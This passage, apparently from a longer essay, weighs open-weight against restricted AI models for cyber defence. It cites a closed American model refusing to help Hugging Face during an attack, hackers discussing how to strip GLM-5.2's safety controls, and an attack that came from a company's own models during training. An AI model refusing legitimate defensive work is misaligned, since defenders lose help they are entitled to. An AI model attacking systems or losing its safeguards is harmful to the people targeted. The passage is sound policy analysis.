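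The example quickly entered the political debate. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the attack came from a closed model and that an open one helped the defence. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors, but that a US ban on them would have denied Hugging Face the tool it used.

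Hugging Face was more careful, saying the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to choose and test a model of their own before an emergency. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that the company did not name the American model that had refused. Developers of closed models could also solve part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, as OpenAI has done with a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. Defenders without approval would still lack access during an attack, and approved defenders would still need to send sensitive records to another company.

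### The case for restriction

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, whereas a company that withholds them can still publish them later. AI Frontiers argues for openness but concedes this point. It also accepts that a closed developer can stop customers from retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

R Street's essay also contains evidence for this side. It reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to remove the model's safety controls. Anthropic has long argued that open-weight models lack adequate safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to @IT, a Japanese technology site summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Opponents reply that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves practical obstacles that software attacks do not. RedMonk accepts that capable models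 could bring the cost of writing malware close to zero.

Restriction also gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find 1,000 serious flaws and can repair 200 a month. With a five-month head start, they can repair them all before attackers get a similar model. If an open model with the same ability appears after one month, 800 flaws will still be unrepaired.

Open-weight models are usually four to seven months behind, so a head start of this length is plausible for a leading model. Restricting ordinary agent software would gain defenders little time, because other developers may copy it within days.

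The head start also helps less if defenders cannot use the model. Smaller software projects outside Project Glasswing depended on its members to find flaws in their code.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree less than the public argument suggests. AI Frontiers would, if necessary, accept requiring developers of leading models to get an outside evaluation before release and share the findings with government institutes. Many of the remaining disagreements are about facts.

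| Question | Openness looks better if | Restriction looks better if | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon would others have the ability anyway? | Within days or weeks | After many months | Days for some scaffolds, usually months for models |
| Who gains more from an open release? | Defenders, who can study and adapt it | Attackers, who need only one flaw | Hugging Face's defence, against hackers' interest in removing safeguards |
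| Do people act on what they see? | Exposure leads to precautions | Exposure mostly attracts users and money | Both happened with OpenClaw |
| Do defenders use a head start? | Few can get access or repair flaws in time | They repair most serious flaws first | Little public data |

The second question is the hardest to answer from single cases, because Hugging Face chose to publicise its successful defence, while a criminal who uses an open model has a strong reason to keep quiet. The July attack is also weak evidence for or against open weights, because it came from a company's own models during training and a ban on open models would not have prevented it.

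Better data on the last question would be easier to collect. Glasswing's members could publish how many flaws they found, how many had patches, and how many users had installed them by the time open models caught up.

The sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof, and more data may not settle that. AI Frontiers argues that a government should have confident evidence of harm before it restricts a general-purpose technology. Someone more worried about irreversible releases will want evidence of safety before the weights go online. Even if they agreed on every fact in the table, someone with the first view would release a new model whose risks nobody has measured, while someone with the second would wait.
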